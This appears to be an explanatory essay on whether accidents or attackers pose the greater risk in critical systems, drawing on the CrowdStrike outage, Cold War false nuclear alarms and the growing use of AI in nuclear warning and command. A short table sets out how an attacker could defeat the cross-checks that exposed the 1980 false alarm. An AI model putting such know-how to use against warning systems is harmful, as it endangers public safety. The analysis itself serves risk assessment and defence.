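The file was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices were affected. These were less than 1 per cent of Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

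Falcon also contains machine learning models, but the faulty file held ordinary detection rules. Like the case of Cloudflare's oversized feature file, this case is therefore evidence about how updates spread, not about AI mistakes. A company that updates a language model for all its customers at once could spread a fault just as widely.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, in which a small group of computers receives each file first. If CrowdStrike had stopped after a first group of 1 per cent, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging would have helped here because a crash is immediate and obvious. A less visible fault could pass through every stage unnoticed, and an attacker who tampered with an update could make it do nothing until a chosen date.

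### False warnings of nuclear attack

During the Cold War, early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks several times. In North America, a command called NORAD collected data from satellites and radars and sent its analysis to other command posts, including the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers.

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that data from software simulating an attack had somehow reached the live display. According to Robert Gates, later the head of the CIA, whose account it quotes, a military aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that 250 missiles were coming, then that there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, the aide called again to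 say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Ten fighter planes and the president's emergency command aircraft took off during the alarm, though the president was not aboard.

The false alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a message that NORAD continuously sent to test the communication lines. The message had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that a faulty 46-cent chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

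Six days earlier, 2,020 missiles had appeared on one command post's display for six seconds, and 9,000 on another's, according to a declassified memo from the US Department of Defense. On 6 June, the false warnings returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

The third case occurred on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker near Moscow and Soviet satellites reported missile launches from the United States. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this as a time of high tension over missiles in Europe. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute attributes the alarm to a rare alignment of the satellites with sunlight on high clouds. The satellites had detected real light, which a computer mistook for launches, so an engineer would have found no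 broken part. Petrov reported a false alarm, apparently because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He was right, but he had less evidence than the Americans had in 1980. Several levels of command above him would also have assessed the warning, so it is too simple to say that he alone prevented a war.

### What an attacker would do differently

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the American command posts decided within minutes that the data of 3 June were false. An attacker who wanted to cause a false alarm could try to remove each of them:

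| Why staff doubted the warning | What an attacker could try |
|---|---|
| Satellites and radars had detected nothing | Falsify their data too |
| The numbers followed no logical pattern | Choose numbers that fit a real attack |
| The command posts saw different numbers | Send the same numbers to all of them |

Independent sensors are very good protection against chance. Suppose satellites and radars each raise one false alarm a year, lasting 10 minutes. If the alarms are independent, the number of times per year that they overlap is

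$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{10 + 10}{525{,}600} \approx \frac{1}{26{,}000},$$

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. They would therefore agree by accident about once in 26,000 years. But if one alarm in a hundred has a shared cause that sets off both systems, they would agree about once a century. Someone able to falsify both could make them agree during a crisis.

An attacker could also exploit false alarms to hide a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether staff who handled the stray data well could have dealt with an attack that followed it. Staff who learn to distrust a system because of its false alarms may hesitate when a warning is real.

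Officials disagreed about how dangerous the 1980 alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to unleashing nuclear war, since starting the bombers' engines was only a precaution and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said that recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". GAO later testified that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views can be right, because nobody was about to order a launch, but Soviet officers might have seen American planes preparing to take off and responded. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the alarms could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

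### AI in warning and command systems

None of these false warnings came from AI. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes current US early-warning systems as semi-automated and says AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

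*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June minute by minute and finds that keeping a human in the loop, a common proposal, is less reassuring than it sounds. NORAD said after about three minutes that no sensor had detected an attack, but the alert lasted 33 minutes. In the meantime, an officer called a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Staff took a display of random numbers seriously even though they could see the satellite data themselves. If an AI system had produced the display, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its conclusion.

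The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that because AI already supports intelligence analysis and targeting, it could influence what leaders believe before they make any decision about nuclear weapons. Leaders may also have too little time to check its assessments. The organisation recommends regular independent reviews of the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use, which would cover both faults and attackers. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could contribute to a war without malice by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

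A reported incident from spring 2026 shows how a false report could start such a process. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report falsely stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) says that an analyst had used a language model to write the report, and that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required a long series of further steps after a boarding. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that the story rests on four anonymous sources and attributes the misidentification of the cargo to the analyst, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the model.

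Governments have not agreed on what to do. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations reports a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed it or abstained. Some states may have opposed it for reasons other than human control, since the text also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use.

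### What incident records say about intent

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database and found some malicious intent in 8. In two of the 8, the supposedly malicious party was software. Characters in a video game exploited a bug in one, and Wikipedia bots kept making competing edits in the other. A third incident involved a fake video of an official, which is a harmful use of AI rather than an adversarial input to it. The other 84 incidents had no malicious intent, but they did not necessarily all begin with a faulty upstream component.

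These figures are also old. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database had more than 1,000 incidents by 2025. Fraudsters also have far better tools now than they did in 2021.

The share of incidents that involve an adversary depends heavily on what a database collects. About 91 per cent of the incidents that Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed had no malicious intent. In the Agent Incident Registry, which includes many vulnerability disclosures, only 19 per cent of records had no adversary-supplied trigger.

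The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks, instead classifies risks by whether people or AI systems cause them, whether they arise before or after deployment, and whether the outcome is intended. Its entries come from published documents, so counting them by intent would show what their authors worry about, not how often each kind of harm occurs. Grey and Segerie note that many of the risks do not fit a single category.

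Some events are never recorded. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of this before June 1980. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until 2012. Attackers also have reasons to hide what they do. A database that counts incidents would give the CrowdStrike outage the same weight as one offensive reply from a chatbot.

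### Why past counts reveal little about the worst outcomes

Even a complete record could mislead, because the most common kind of incident may not be the kind that does the most harm. Take the 84 incidents without malicious intent as accidents and the other 8 as attacks, and let the smallest recorded incident do 1 unit of harm. Suppose that a share $1/x^2$ of accidents do more than $x$ units of harm, while for attacks the share is $1/x$. The expected numbers are then as follows:

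| Harm greater than | Accidents | Attacks | Attacks as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 84 | 8 | 9% |
| 10 units | 0.84 | 0.8 | 49% |
| 100 units | 0.0084 | 0.08 | 90% |
| 1,000 units | 0.00008 | 0.008 | 99% |

Under the assumptions in the table, most recorded incidents are accidents, but attacks cause most of the worst outcomes. If the two formulas were swapped, accidents would outnumber attacks at every level of harm. The record could hardly settle which assumption is right, because it would probably contain no incident that does more than 100 units of harm in either case. The chance that none of the 92 incidents exceeds that level is 92 per cent under the table's assumptions, and 99 per cent if attacks follow the same formula as accidents.

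The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. Sixty years without a nuclear war caused by a false warning show only that the yearly chance of one is probably below 5 per cent, by the $3/n$ rule for trials in which an event never occurs. Even this bound assumes that the risk stayed constant, and AI could change it.

Near misses provide more data. From January 1979 to June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America and 4 at the next level, but none at the highest level, which would have included the president. The second level had about 3 per cent as many conferences as the first. If the same ratio held between the second level and the highest, the president would have joined a conference about once every 14 years. No conference at the highest level had taken place by 1980, and probably none has since. The ratio may be lower at the top because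 staff check more evidence before they involve the president, but it would not be a useful guide if an attacker falsified that evidence.

### Accidents or attackers first?

One argument for prioritizing accidents comes from normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. As Williams and Yampolskiy explain, it holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on each other. Operators cannot understand such an accident as it happens. Adding AI tends to make a system harder to understand, so these accidents should become more common.

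Supporters of high reliability theory reply that some organisations run dangerous systems for long periods without major accidents, thanks to constant training, backups and a strong safety culture. But a good record can make staff complacent, and their habits may slowly drift from written procedures. According to an attempt to reconcile the two theories, cited by Williams and Yampolskiy, an inevitable accident may still take longer to happen than the system will be in use. Normal accident theory therefore gives a reason to expect accidents but not an estimate of how soon a catastrophic one will occur.

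Attackers deserve priority mainly because a catastrophe usually requires several safeguards to fail together. Independent faults rarely coincide, but an attacker can work on the safeguards one by one and choose when to act. AI may also increase the number of capable attackers. Grey and Segerie warn that one motivated person with AI assistance could do what used to take a team of experts.

However, few attackers want a catastrophe. A criminal who demands a ransom needs victims who can pay, and a government that attacks another has to fear retaliation. These incentives don't limit the damage from faults. The CrowdStrike update accidentally shut down hospitals and airlines around the world on the same morning, which many extortionists would avoid doing.

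Much of the disagreement is about how independent the safeguards are. If the hospitals' stock databases, shelf counts and low-stock alarms all run on one cloud provider, a single fault could disable all three, and accidents may be the greater danger. Moving the alarms to a second provider would remove most of that risk. An attacker could still break into both providers, so attacks would make up a larger share of a smaller total risk.
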